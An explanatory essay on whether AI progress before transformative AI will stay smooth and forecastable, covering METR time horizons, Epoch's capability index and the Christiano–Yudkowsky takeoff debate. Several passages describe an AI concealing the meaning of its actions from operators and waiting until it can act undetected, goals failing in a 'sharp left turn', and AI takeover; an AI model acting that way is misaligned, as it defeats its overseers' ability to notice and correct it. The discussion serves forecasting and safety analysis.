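# Will AI progress stay smooth in the final period before transformative AI, and can that period be forecast from earlier trends?

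## What it means for AI progress to be smooth, fast or predictable

Transformative AI is artificial intelligence that changes the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Forecasters who expect it disagree about the final period, the last few years or months before it arrives. Some hold that AI will keep improving along trends researchers can already measure until transformative AI arrives. Others hold that the final period can differ so sharply from earlier progress that past trends are little help in predicting it.

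The disagreement matters because governments and AI companies have to prepare for the final period before it begins, and so must rely on forecasts. A regulator that takes two years to write a rule needs two years' warning. A safety test developed on this year's models will be useful next year only if next year's models are similar enough. CeSIA's *Takeoff*, a textbook chapter from the French Centre for AI Safety, gives the example of jailbreaks, which are inputs that trick a model into ignoring its safety rules. Developers now patch a jailbreak after someone finds it. If models improved fast enough, developers might have to fix every jailbreak before release, because there would be no time to do it afterwards. Takeoff, in the chapter's title, is the passage from roughly human-level AI to AI far beyond it. It may start during the final period or only after the world has begun to change.

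### Three separate questions

Progress is smooth when it moves in small steps on a stated measure, whatever its speed. It is fast when it advances a lot per year, and predictable when someone can work out beforehand roughly where it will be at a later date. Writers on takeoff often conflate these. CeSIA separates speed from continuity, but then describes continuous progress as following predictable patterns and treats continuity as a measure of "surprise". This makes predictability part of the definition of smoothness, although progress can have either one without the other.

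Smoothness, speed and predictability are separate properties of AI progress. If AI improved through hundreds of small discoveries, at a pace that depended on funding, chip supply and luck, progress would be smooth but very hard to forecast. If a company announced the date on which it would switch to a data centre ten times larger, its next model might be far ahead of the last, and everybody would have expected the jump. Smooth progress can also be very fast. If AI far beyond human level needed only three times the computing power of the first human-level system, and companies were tripling their computing power every year, takeoff would last one year without any large step.

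Progress can also depart from a trend in two ways. A jump is a single step worth many years of progress at the earlier rate, while a trend break is a lasting change in slope, with or without a jump. If a score that has risen 10 points a year jumps 40 points overnight and then returns to its earlier rate, the old forecast is 40 points too low from then on, and the error is obvious right away. If the slope instead doubles to 20 points a year, the old forecast is only 2.5 points too low after three months, which is easy to mistake for noise, but it is 40 points too low after four years and the gap keeps growing. People who prepare for jumps may therefore miss a trend break until it has run for some time.

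### A smooth curve whose end is hard to see

Growth can be smooth and still be hard to predict. For example, suppose a quantity follows the formula 5/(5 − t), where t is time in years. A forecaster observes it at year 0 and year 2 and fits an exponential curve through the two points, which grows by the same percentage every year (here about 29%).

| Year | Actual value, 5/(5 − t) | Exponential through years 0 and 2 |
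|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1.25 | 1.29 |
| 2 | 1.67 | 1.67 |
| 3 | 2.5 | 2.15 |
| 4 | 5 | 2.8 |
| 4.9 | 50 | 3.5 |

At year 1 the exponential is off by about 3%, which almost any real measurement error would hide. At year 4 it gives little more than half the true value, and at year 4.9 about a fourteenth of it.

The middle column has no jumps or sudden changes in slope. Its growth rate is 1/(5 − t), which rises from 20% a year at the start to 100% a year at year 4 and 1,000% a year at year 4.9. Each doubling takes half as long as the one before, so the first takes 2.5 years, the second 1.25 and the third about 0.6. This curve is a hyperbola. A quantity grows exponentially when it grows in proportion to its size (dy/dt = ky), but it follows this hyperbola when it grows in proportion to the square of its size (dy/dt = y²/5). AI progress could take this form if better AI speeds up the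 work of improving AI.

A forecaster who knew the form of the curve could have predicted the later values from the same two observations. Dividing 1 by each yearly value gives 1, 0.8, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2, a straight line that reaches zero at year 5, when the quantity itself would be infinite. No real quantity becomes infinite, so this forecast would also fail eventually. Something, perhaps a shortage of chips or electricity, has to slow the growth before year 5, and the formula can't be used to predict when.

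### What the vertical axis measures

Taking the reciprocal turned an explosive curve into a straight line without changing the underlying facts. Real measures of AI progress differ in much the same way, so progress can be "smooth" or "fast" on one measure but not on another. Most of the evidence in this dispute comes from three measures.

**Pretraining loss.** Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a language model learns to predict text before it is trained to follow instructions or carry out tasks. Pretraining loss measures how badly the model predicts text it has not seen. The model assigns a probability to every possible next word or word fragment, and the loss is the average negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the one that actually came next. With natural logarithms, a loss of 1 means that the true continuation typically got a probability of about 37%, and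 a loss of 0.5 means about 61%. Some papers report the same quantity as log-perplexity.

A language model's loss can be calculated exactly with little compute. It can keep improving after an exam score would have reached its maximum, although it cannot reach zero because nobody can predict text perfectly. But a given fall in loss does not correspond to a fixed gain in anything people care about. A fall of 0.1 might bring no noticeable new ability, or several. Losses on different kinds of text, such as novels and computer code, are not comparable either.

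METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, devised a measure called the **time horizon**. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) defines it as the time humans typically take to do tasks that a model completes with a 50% success rate. In the AXRP podcast episode *David Rein on METR Time Horizons*, Rein, a METR researcher, explained that an ordinary benchmark, a fixed set of test problems, covers a fairly narrow band of difficulty. Once models go from failing most of it to passing most of it, it is no longer informative, so it can't show a trend over many years. METR's tasks span a much wider range. Picking out the file likely to contain a password takes a person a few seconds, and writing a short script to process a table of data takes minutes. One of the hardest tasks, repairing a neural network whose internal representations of words have been scrambled,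 takes eight hours.

METR pays skilled professionals to attempt the tasks and takes an average of the successful times, with expert estimates where it has no usable attempts. It then runs the model on the whole set and fits a curve for the chance of success p on a task of human length t:

log(p/(1 − p)) = α − β log₂ t

Here α reflects the model's ability and β reflects how quickly its success falls off as tasks get longer. At p = ½ the left side is zero, so the horizon is 2^(α/β).

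A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that would take a person about two hours; the model usually finishes much sooner, and it cannot do every task of that length. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5, which has a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, always succeeded at around a third of tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, always failed at around a third, and was inconsistent on the rest. The tasks are mostly self-contained software work that a computer can mark. In a note on the measure's limits, METR (2026) reported horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that require a model to operate a computer by sight. The same note gave Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes.

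The slope of the trend is more certain than any single point on it. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, a post on the forum LessWrong, ErnestScribbler (2026) reran the analysis with the uncertainty in the human times included. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variant, but a systematic error in those times as large as the spread between individual people would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The post did not test whether METR's stronger professionals tended to take the harder tasks, which could bias the slope itself.

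Steady growth in time horizons does not necessarily mean steady gains in ability. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 models without assuming that difficulty rises in step with the logarithm of the time tasks take humans. They found that between about 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks are hardly more difficult for AI. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold gains. If models' ability improved at a constant rate, their time horizons would still jump as they crossed that range.

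The problem of the hyperbola also arises in real data on the time horizon. METR compared several shapes for models released between early 2019 and March 2025, and an exponential fitted much better than either a straight line or a hyperbola. This is good evidence about those six years, but it does not exclude a curve that stays close to exponential for a long time and then steepens. METR similarly notes that the early part of an S-shaped curve, which eventually flattens, looks like an exponential, so tiny differences in early data can imply very different ceilings.

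If AI ever becomes able to do any task a person can, its time horizon must at some point grow faster than exponentially, because it would then have no longest task, and exponential growth can't reach an unlimited horizon in finite time. METR calls this a good argument but warns that there is little data on how the growth would steepen. In the forecasting model of the group AI Futures, changing the parameter that governs this steepening can move the predicted arrival of the first AI able to automate coding anywhere between 2028 and 2050.

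The **Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)**, from the research institute Epoch AI, combines 41 benchmarks into one score per model. Epoch AI assumes that a model's score on a benchmark rises along an S-shaped curve as the model's capability increases relative to the benchmark's difficulty, and estimates the capabilities and difficulties that best fit the known results. Models tested on both an old benchmark and a newer, harder one link the two, so the scale can continue after the old benchmark stops being informative.

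ECI scores have no natural zero. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* fixed the scale by setting Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 130 and GPT-5 to 150, so GPT-5's higher score does not mean it is 15% more capable. According to Epoch AI, a gain from 100 to 110 should in theory be as impressive as one from 140 to 150. But this depends on the assumed S-curve, and a different curve would stretch some parts of the scale and compress others.

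When the index came out, 5 points corresponded roughly to one doubling of the time horizon. By that rule, the 20 points from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to GPT-5 amount to four doublings, or a sixteenfold longer horizon. A straight line on the index is therefore an exponential on the time horizon, and the same models can seem to improve slowly on one chart and very fast on the other. The claim that AI is improving exponentially has no definite meaning unless it specifies the measure.

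The choice of tasks matters as much as the choice of scale. In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) updated METR's measurements in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update added much longer and more open-ended tasks, and models did worse on work that called for judgement than on work a computer could check. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares horizons at 80% reliability inferred from ECI scores with figures from work inside two AI companies. The inferred horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's own and 41 times as long as Google's. Some of that gap is expected, since real work is messier than METR's test tasks. But Naam also found that OpenAI's internal horizon grew far more slowly from June to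 October 2026 than extrapolations had implied, so on this comparison the choice of tasks affects the measured speed of progress as well as its level.

People who agree on a measure can still disagree about what it shows. Anthropic keeps an internal version of the index, AECI, and METR has published a graph of it. In *dprkay's Shortform*, the pseudonymous LessWrong commenter dprkay (2026) redrew that graph with different trend lines and with none. The commenter concluded that METR's analysis counts against a jump alone, but that the points fit quite well with a jump at the arrival of Mythos, Anthropic's largest line of models, followed by a slope 1.63 times the earlier one. This was an informal exercise on a graph whose underlying data METR was mostly not allowed to share. Still, it suggests that a handful of points may be too few to distinguish a jump from a trend break. Release dates add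 to the difficulty, because when a company holds a model back for a year, the public chart shows a jump where the company's internal chart shows a slope.

### Where the dispute began

The argument is much older than any of these measures. In 1965 the British mathematician I. J. Good pointed out that designing machines is itself intellectual work, so a machine better than people at all such work could design still better machines, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow. In 1993 the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge argued that the old ways of predicting the future would fail once greater-than-human intelligence had been created. The two sides took roughly their present form in 2008, when the economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky debated on the blog Overcoming Bias. Yudkowsky thought that a single project might build an AI that rewrote itself, and that this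 AI could go from modest ability to overwhelming superiority in weeks or even hours. Hanson replied that lasting advances usually come from many small innovations that spread between firms, so no one project was likely to leave the rest of the world behind. He still took seriously the prospect of a world economy that doubles every few weeks or months. They disagreed about whether one system would leap ahead or the whole economy would speed up together. The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano later turned the second picture into a criterion about economic growth.

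## The case that the final period will be smooth

In *Takeoff speeds*, Christiano (2018) predicted a slow takeoff, which he defined as world output doubling over some complete four-year interval before it first doubles within one year, and over eight years before it first doubles within two. In *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, the blogger Scott Alexander puts the present doubling time at about 25 years, which is growth of a little under 3% a year. Doubling in four years requires growth of about 19% a year, and doubling in one year requires 100%. Christiano was therefore predicting several years of growth at six or seven times today's rate before anything more extreme, though he gave a fast takeoff about one chance in three.

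"Complete" most naturally means that the four-year interval has to end before the one-year interval begins. Otherwise, if output stood still for three years and doubled in the fourth, the four years would count as a doubling only because of the last year. A hyperbola like the one in the previous section passes this test. On such a curve, the time left before the end is always twice the current doubling time, so the four-year doubling runs from eight to four years before the end, and the one-year doubling runs from two years to one year before it. An economy fails the test if it grows 3% a year until a new AI doubles it within twelve months, because it grew only 13% in the four years before that.

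AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI, checked the general form of the rule against estimates of past world output. It looked for exceptions, meaning times when output doubled in some number of years without having doubled earlier over a period four times as long. The only ones it found were between 10,000 BC and 3,000 BC. Output figures for that period are little more than guesses, and the Industrial Revolution, for which the figures are much better, fit the rule. This is a fair reason to start from Christiano's view, although every economy in the record relied on human thinking.

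"Slow takeoff" is a misleading name for what Christiano described. He expected AI that could raise world growth to something like 50% a year to arrive only years before AI that could raise it to 100%. The philosopher Nick Bostrom had earlier used "slow takeoff" for a transition lasting decades or centuries, "moderate" for months or years and "fast" for minutes to days, so Christiano's slow takeoff is moderate on Bostrom's scale. The researcher Tom Davidson, whose model Alexander later discussed in *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds*, predicted about three years between AI that can do 20% of human jobs, weighted by economic value, and AI that can do all of them.

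Christiano argued that a slow takeoff means AI has a larger effect sooner, because weaker AI would transform the world before the strongest AI existed. In a September 2021 online debate with him, Yudkowsky objected that this is "sooner" only relative to the arrival of superintelligence. People who expect a slow takeoff usually expect the large effects at a later date.

### From a slightly worse system to a steady curve

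Christiano's first reason for expecting the economy to pass his test is that, for most things worth building, a slightly worse version is easier to work out. If many people are trying to build something, and a slightly worse version is almost as good, someone will build that version first. So someone will have slightly less intelligent AI before anyone has incredibly intelligent AI, and Christiano held that this earlier AI would already bring nearly the same growth and military power.

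Investors who can see large profits in a weaker AI will not wait for a stronger one. Christiano argued that if a company can raise a certain sum to train an AI that could take over the world, then six months earlier it would almost certainly have been worth someone's while to raise half that sum for an AI that could only transform the world, and collect six months of enormous profits. The first AI with very large effects should therefore be one that only just repays its cost, and later ones should improve on it gradually.

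Heavy investment also uses up the easy gains. Christiano said in the debate that he is surprised when research produces something worth far more than it cost, but not at all surprised when it produces something worth far less. A single project may suddenly start working once its programmers learn about a standard training technique. He thought this happens all the time to individual projects but rarely to the leading ones, whose teams have already tried the easy improvements. In 2021 he put spending on AI research at about $10 billion a year and on hardware research at about $100 billion, and he expected the total to reach trillions before AI took over its own development.

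Deep learning already looked to Christiano like an industry of this kind. One of its most celebrated advances was the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, which replaced an older design called the LSTM. As he remembered it, an LSTM with later refinements is only about a factor of three behind a transformer at modelling language. He said that new ideas increasingly gave the same improvement as a modest increase in model size, which a company could buy instead.

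Many small gains also add up to a more predictable total than a few large ones. Suppose a year's progress is the sum of 100 equal, independent improvements, and the typical error in guessing each one is as large as the improvement itself. Because the errors partly cancel, the typical error in the total is only 10%. If four larger improvements made up the same total, it would be 50%, since the relative error falls with the square root of the number of improvements. Smooth progress is therefore easier to predict, but only if the improvements are independent and none is much larger than the rest.

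Yudkowsky doubted that the money would go to the work that led to the decisive AI. He borrowed the investor Peter Thiel's term "secrets" for valuable facts that people could find out but that few have. A field can be crowded overall while very few people work in some parts of it. The Wright brothers worked in a small part of the much larger business of building vehicles, and investment elsewhere in that business didn't produce the intermediate steps before the first aeroplane. If the decisive AI came from a similarly neglected part of the field, somebody could spend $1 billion on it before anyone else had spent $100 million, even if trillions had gone into AI as a whole.

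Christiano found this unlikely because companies already use much the same methods for everything. A technique that helped with general problem-solving but with none of the things people were doing with machine learning would be strange. Yudkowsky conceded that powerful AI might come from the well-funded mainstream of the field, but he would not accept that as the default. *Foom and Doom 1*, a later essay on the Alignment Forum, addresses the argument that somebody would already have found a much better kind of AI if one existed. It concedes that sudden breakthroughs which could have come many years earlier are rare where the potential profit is extreme, but gives the "torpedo" baseball bat of 2025 and wheels on suitcases as examples of obvious ideas that markets overlooked for decades. Neither field had anything like AI's research budget, though, so the examples do little to weaken an argument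 that rests on the size of that budget.

### Why AI would overtake human researchers gradually

Christiano argued that an AI that can improve itself will overtake human researchers when it is about as fast as they are. He asked why it would overtake them only once it could double its ability in ten seconds, if there was an earlier time when doubling took a year. He compared this with human culture, which overtook biological evolution as the main source of change when it became as fast as evolution, rather than when it was already infinitely faster.

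For example, suppose human researchers produce one unit of progress a year. AI adds an eighth of a unit in the first year, and its contribution doubles every year after that. Over seven years, the combined annual totals are 1.125, 1.25, 1.5, 2, 3, 5 and 9 units. AI matches the human contribution in the fourth year, which doubles the rate of progress compared with humans alone. The total grows by 11% between the first two years and by 80% between the last two. This is a large trend break, but it is spread over several years without a jump. Christiano expected a fairly rapid change of slope like this when AI's contribution matched that of humans, and he estimated that AI's usefulness would then take about a year to double, rather than weeks.

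Progress could still jump at the very end, when the last people leave the research process. Suppose people do 1% of the work and AI does the other 99% a hundred times faster than they could. Research then runs about 50 times faster than it did with people alone, and removing them doubles that to 100 times. But if AI is 10,000 times faster at its share, removing the people raises the speed of research from about 99 times the original to 10,000 times. Christiano answered that by then people will be making modest improvements to the output and will no longer be a sharp bottleneck. In Alexander's version of the argument, the human labour needed for each breakthrough shrinks to about 0.001 hours before it reaches zero. This gradual decline requires companies to hand over each part of the work soon after AI can do it, which they have good commercial reasons to do.

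Christiano also asked how long a given AI, working without people, would need to improve itself to far beyond human level. He thought this time would fall along an ordinary curve, and his rough guess was that it halves every year. The table shows the case where it is eight years today and each system, once started, works alone until it finishes.

| System started in | Time it needs | Finishes in |
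|---|---|---|
| Year 0 | 8 years | Year 8 |
| Year 1 | 4 years | Year 5 |
| Year 2 | 2 years | Year 4 |
| Year 3 | 1 year | Year 4 |
| Year 4 | 6 months | Year 4.5 |
| Year 5 | 3 months | Year 5.25 |

The systems that finish takeoff earliest are those that need between one and two years to complete it. The exact optimum is about 17 months, or 1.44 times the halving time. A system that could complete takeoff in two hours would not appear until about year 15, some eleven years after a slower one had finished. But this result depends on the halving time. If the time needed for takeoff halved every month, the first complete takeoff would last about six weeks.

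Yudkowsky agreed that an AI able to do this in two years would come before one able to do it in two hours, but not that it would come more than two years earlier. Ajeya Cotra, a researcher who had joined the discussion, suggested that the two men differed over what happens when AI first becomes able to do it at all. Earlier systems would never finish, however long they ran. Yudkowsky expected the time needed to drop from infinite straight to something short, while Christiano expected it to drop to something long and then decline. Christiano said this was probably the main disagreement. In the table, if every system before year 5 would get stuck, the first takeoff would last three months. Neither man had data on this in 2021, since no AI could carry on AI research by itself, and Christiano's yearly halving was a guess from the general pace of hardware and software.

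### Twelve months, then six, then three

Christiano imagined that AI would eventually make people and AI together twice as good at advancing the field of AI. The next doubling might take six months, and the one after that three. Yudkowsky asked whether journal editors would also have to work twice as fast. Christiano replied that he meant total research output, with any real bottlenecks taken into account.

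If the first doubling takes 12 months and each later one takes half as long as the one before, the total is

12 + 6 + 3 + 1.5 + … = 12/(1 − ½) = 24 months.

After n doublings, 24/2ⁿ months remain. After five doublings, research is 32 times as productive as at the start and about three weeks remain. After ten, it is about a thousand times as productive and 17 hours remain. Every step is a doubling, but infinitely many of them fit into two years. This curve is the earlier hyperbola with a different time scale.

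A steady sequence of this kind gives little warning. The first doubling takes one of the two years, and the fourth begins only three months before the end. A regulator who needs two years to write a rule would have to start before the first doubling, while research was still at its old speed.

The end date also depends heavily on how much shorter each doubling is than the last. If each takes 70% as long as the one before, the doublings take 40 months in total instead of 24. At 90% they take ten years, and at 100% growth is exponential, with a doubling every year and no end date. Someone who has seen only the first doubling cannot tell these cases apart. The second would last 6, 8.4, 10.8 or 12 months, and if measurements are noisy, even seeing it might not be enough to distinguish them. Christiano's argument therefore gives a reason to expect small steps, but not the ratio between successive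 doublings that a forecaster would need to date the end.

Yudkowsky did not think anyone could plot AI progress on the vertical axis of a graph. Christiano proposed either tracking how quickly the computing power needed for a fixed task falls, or holding resources constant and tracking the quality of the output. Yudkowsky thought the first measure would be interesting but might have no bearing on anything important.

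### Where Christiano expected exceptions

Christiano thought a sudden takeoff was very likely if people refused to use AI to speed up AI research, or were unable to for reasons unrelated to its ability, and then one day became willing. In the seven-year example above, suppose a ban keeps AI out of research until the sixth year, when AI could do four units of research for every one that humans do. On the day the ban ends, research becomes five times as fast, even if the models have not suddenly improved. Laws, safety rules and company policy could produce such a delay, so a restriction meant to give people more time could make the later change more abrupt.

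A sudden jump in spending could have a similar effect. Christiano said his view would move towards Yudkowsky's if cumulative research spending rose from $100 billion to $1 trillion in a single year. He also accepted that human investment might surge right around the start of takeoff. If automating AI research had been neglected until then, work on it might grow from a few individuals to a company spending $10 billion within a few years.

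Fields with little investment are a third exception. Christiano attributed the sudden progress of DeepMind's AlphaGo at the board game Go to a large laboratory taking up work that individual programmers had been doing. He did not think such a shift could happen again in an industry that had already spent trillions. A new competitor that was improving faster could also produce a large gain, but he expected it to enter the market while its product was still slightly worse than the existing one.

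These exceptions make the forecast depend on when transformative AI arrives. Christiano said in 2021 that his prediction would fail if AI reached the point of large-scale engineering in space by 2025, because important assumptions behind it would not have held. The investment that was supposed to make progress smooth would not yet have happened.

### Whether the precursor has nearly the same effect

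Yudkowsky granted that every powerful system has precursors. An hour before the first nuclear reactor became self-sustaining at the University of Chicago, it was an almost self-sustaining pile of uranium and graphite, but it produced no useful power. The Wright brothers built prototypes before the Flyer, but none flew at even a fifth of its speed. A year before Bitcoin, nobody had launched a cryptocurrency with 95% of the same ideas and a tenth of the transactions. So a precursor may share most of a system's technology and have almost none of its effect, and Christiano's economic argument depends on the precursor's effect.

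A small difference in ability can also change what an AI has reason to do. Yudkowsky imagined an AI that could hide 95% of the meaning of its actions from its operators. If it wanted something they would not allow, it would have reason to wait. An AI confident that it could hide everything could act on what it wanted. The two AIs would have similar abilities on any reasonable scale, but an observer would see nothing unusual from the first and a disaster from the second.

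Thresholds outside AI can also delay its economic effects. Yudkowsky noted that researchers could already design a vaccine in a day, so designing one in an hour would save almost no time, because approval takes far longer. A self-driving car that can handle 99% of road situations has almost no commercial value. He expected regulation to keep most improvements out of the economy until AI was strong enough to bypass the regulators. World output would stay on its trend until then, and Christiano's test would fail even if AI had improved steadily.

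Christiano answered that the early growth would come from factories, robots, solar panels, mining equipment, semiconductors and data centres. Some jurisdictions might refuse to build these things, but it's unlikely that all of them would. He also expected companies to use AI mostly to improve hardware and software, which doesn't require the regulatory approval that new drugs do. Cotra pointed out that Google was already using machine learning to manage the load on its chips, and that programmers had begun to use Codex, OpenAI's early coding model, for routine work.

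This is a good answer on whether AI can speed up AI research, but a weaker one on whether the speedup will appear in world output. Yudkowsky gave the example of an economy in which computer manufacturing is 2.5% of output and quadruples, which by itself raises the total by only 7.5%. The industry that matters most to AI could therefore double twice while the world economy was still far from doubling in four years. Christiano had chosen output as an indicator of other large effects, including military ones. If Yudkowsky is right about regulation, output growth will hardly change before those effects arrive, so a failed test would not show that AI progress had been abrupt.

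Yudkowsky's main evidence that a small change in design can have an enormous effect was the difference between chimpanzees and humans. Christiano replied that evolution selects for whatever helps an animal leave descendants, and for most of a chimpanzee's life scientific ability has little to do with that. A simple change that would greatly improve scientific ability could therefore go unused for millions of years. AI developers, by contrast, want their systems to be useful, so they will make such a change as soon as they find it. Alexander compared evolution to a company that designs brilliant products for years without a sales department. When it finally opens one, sales jump from almost nothing to millions, but only because the chief executive had neglected something obvious.

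Yudkowsky agreed that the path to general ability should look somewhat different when people are aiming for it, but he thought Christiano had explained away a counterexample without offering evidence for a smooth relation between design and effect. He argued that human evolution shows that a fairly small addition to a brain can produce many abilities at once. Developers who want those abilities may still have to find that addition first, and there may be no half-useful version to sell before they do.

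Christiano offered to predict gradual progress on any measure that Yudkowsky cared about, including jobs, revenue and benchmark scores. His reply about evolution is strongest for measures like these, which developers can observe and work towards. He also said that the features of a technology that nobody is optimising change rapidly all the time. Pretraining minimises loss, and developers then select for the abilities they test or sell. AI research is one of those abilities, since every AI company would profit from automating it. No developer would sell an AI's ability to deceive its operators, so Christiano's argument gives much less reason to expect that this ability will grow slowly enough for the operators to notice.

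## The case that the last stage can break from earlier trends

In a published debate (Yudkowsky and Christiano, 2021), Yudkowsky agreed that AI develops through intermediate steps. He said that any process has some step that is continuous on some level, but that its effects can still arrive all at once. For example, someone might have flown a small plane into a building before 11 September 2001, but the world would not have reacted with a scaled-down version of its response to the later attacks. Yudkowsky expected world output to grow at about 5% a year until an AI killed everyone within seconds, without the years of very fast growth that Christiano predicted.

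Research spending pays for an AI design, the design gives the AI some level of ability, that ability affects how fast AI improves, and AI then changes the economy. Yudkowsky made an argument about each of these steps, and a sharp change in any one could be enough to break the trend.

### A small change in the brain

Natural selection shaped hominids, the human branch of the primate family, for tasks such as chipping stone tools and outwitting one another, not for nuclear engineering. Yet essentially the same brain later mastered the physics, chemistry and metallurgy needed for a reactor. Because natural selection works by adding a fairly small number of genes, Yudkowsky inferred that a fairly small set of changes to something like a chimpanzee can add many abilities at once. He estimated that chimpanzees have at least 95% of the human brain's "technology" but have had far less than 10% of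 the human effect on the environment.

A developer who found a similar change in AI could exploit it much faster than evolution did. Nobody can make a human brain a hundred times larger, but a company could run the same AI on a hundred times as many processors. Yudkowsky thought the company could also run some of the AI's thoughts 10,000 times as fast.

Yudkowsky had made a more detailed argument from the energy brains use in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013). The human brain uses about 20% of the body's energy. If a mutation let it do the same work with 19%, and more thinking had little value, natural selection would favor the saving and brains would shrink. Instead they grew to about four times the size of a chimpanzee's. Better wiring must therefore have made extra brain tissue more valuable, much as cheaper lighting can lead people to spend more on light. Evolution also did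 not take ten times as long to get from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* as from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*. Yudkowsky concluded that better design and larger size can reinforce each other without steeply diminishing returns, though he admitted that the value of a larger brain can't be calculated from fossils.

Christiano replied that evolution had not selected for scientific ability, and he also doubted that humans had a new kind of brain. In a second discussion, with Cotra and Yudkowsky, he guessed that the difference was mostly size, or a continuation of changes already under way in other primates. Brains had been growing at an accelerating rate in primates and birds long before humans appeared. Extrapolating from the relation between brain size and intelligence among humans, he estimated that a brain the size of a chimpanzee's would correspond to a human IQ of about 40, which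 he thought was roughly right for a chimpanzee.

Yudkowsky doubted the comparison, because most people with an IQ of 40 have a damaged brain rather than a small one. He also asked why elephants, whose brains weigh three to four times as much as ours, had not become intelligent if size was what mattered. Cotra replied that elephant brains have fewer synapses, the connections between neurons. When she pressed him, Yudkowsky said that his view did not strictly require a major new algorithm after the human and chimpanzee lines split, though he expected many smaller changes in brain circuitry. On that view, the brain could have changed gradually even if its abilities grew suddenly.

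Culture may explain much of the gap instead. Language lets knowledge accumulate across populations and centuries, so the Moon landing does not show what one brain can do. If humans gained most of their advantage by crossing the threshold where knowledge starts to accumulate, AI cannot gain the same advantage by crossing it again. Yudkowsky raised this objection himself in 2013 and replied that humans might be only 1% of the way past the threshold, and that AIs able to copy whole skills from one another would go much further. This is possible, but language models already get many of the benefits of culture by learning from the text that humans have accumulated, so a jump like the human one would have to come from something else.

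The timescale doesn't transfer easily to AI either, because the estimate depends almost entirely on where in evolutionary history the comparison begins. Yudkowsky noted that humans went from being mediocre at improving their own mental tools to building simple AI in about 10,000 years, a very short time in evolutionary terms. He translated this into a month, or possibly an hour, for AI to go from mediocre to great at improving itself. Ten thousand years is 0.2% of the five million years of hominid evolution, and 0.2% of 70 years of AI research is about seven weeks. If the comparison starts with the first animal brains, about 600 million years ago, the same calculation gives ten hours.

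Nate Soares, Yudkowsky's colleague at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, later applied the human example to AI safety. In *A central AI alignment problem* (2022), he predicted a "sharp left turn", when AI systems start to work very well in areas far beyond their training, including areas that would let them reshape the world as humans do and chimpanzees do not. He expected the training that had kept their goals acceptable to stop working at that point. In a follow-up, Soares compared general ability to a basin, or "capabilities well", that a system slides into once it gets close enough.

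Soares said he was summarising his view rather than arguing for it. *"Sharp Left Turn" discourse*, a review by the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes, also presents the opposite case, that good goals carry over to new situations further than abilities do. Byrnes traces part of the disagreement to different assumptions about how closely people will supervise AI. Soares's claim about ability is easier to test than his claim about goals. Developers can give each new model tasks unlike anything in its training and see whether scores rise gradually or all at once from one model to the next.

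### A loop with a critical point

Yudkowsky compared AI that improves itself to a nuclear chain reaction, in which splitting one uranium atom releases neutrons that may split others. In a chain reaction, the multiplication factor, k, is the average number of neutrons in the next generation for each neutron in this one. For AI, k is the average number of further improvements that each improvement helps the AI find. Either process dies out when k is below 1 and keeps growing when k is above 1. Christiano had argued that AI that is mediocre at self-improvement will come before AI that is great at it. Yudkowsky replied that the process behaves very differently at a k of 0.999 than at a k of 1.001.

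Starting from one neutron, the expected number in generation n is kⁿ.

| Generation | Neutrons if k = 0.999 | Neutrons if k = 1.001 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.90 | 1.11 |
| 1,000 | 0.37 | 2.7 |
| 5,000 | 0.007 | 148 |
| 10,000 | 0.00005 | about 22,000 |

When k is 0.999, the reaction dies out, and all the generations together add up to 1/(1 − 0.999) = 1,000 neutrons. When k is 0.2% higher, at 1.001, the reaction keeps growing, and generation 10,000 alone contains about 22,000 neutrons.

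The two processes diverge slowly, however, and differ by only about a fifth after 100 generations. When k is 1.001, the number of neutrons takes 693 generations to double. If one generation of AI improvements took a day, the first doubling would take almost two years. If it took an hour, the first doubling would take 29 days. Crossing the critical point is thus a small trend break, from shrinking by 0.1% per generation to growing by 0.1%. It becomes abrupt only if k rises well above 1 or the generations are very short.

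Yudkowsky expected that an AI could improve its own software or rent more processors without waiting for a new chip factory. He also predicted that almost every self-improving AI would either stop improving without outside help or improve very quickly. A few might improve slowly and steadily, but he thought the range between these two outcomes could be narrow and that any AI in it would be moving towards rapid improvement.

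Forecasters could still get some warning before the critical point. Suppose human researchers keep supplying improvements, and each improvement leads to an average of k more, each of which leads to k more, and so on. Each human improvement then produces 1/(1 − k) improvements in total, counting itself, which is 2 when k is 0.5, 10 when it is 0.9 and 100 when it is 0.99. If k rose gradually, AI would multiply the output of human researchers tenfold and then a hundredfold before it could continue without them. A forecaster could plot the reciprocal of that multiplier, 1 − k, and see it fall towards zero.

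A fast rise in k would remove the warning, because even half of the hundredfold gain at k = 0.99 takes 69 generations to appear. A new design might raise k from 0.5 to 1.1 in a single step. Small changes in k matter a great deal near the critical point, but that is no reason to think k itself will jump. Yudkowsky has to rely on his other arguments to show that it will.

Christiano rejected the whole model. There is also good reason to doubt that AI still has a critical point to cross. In a 2013 paper, Yudkowsky described a position, which he attributed roughly to Hanson, that the world economy already has a k slightly above 1, because people reinvest what they produce and output grows exponentially. On this view, AI would join a loop that already sustains itself and gradually speed it up. An AI barely able to improve itself alone would then make little difference, since people and AI working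 together would still be faster. Yudkowsky also described the possibility that k stays below 1 because each further gain in ability takes exponentially more work.

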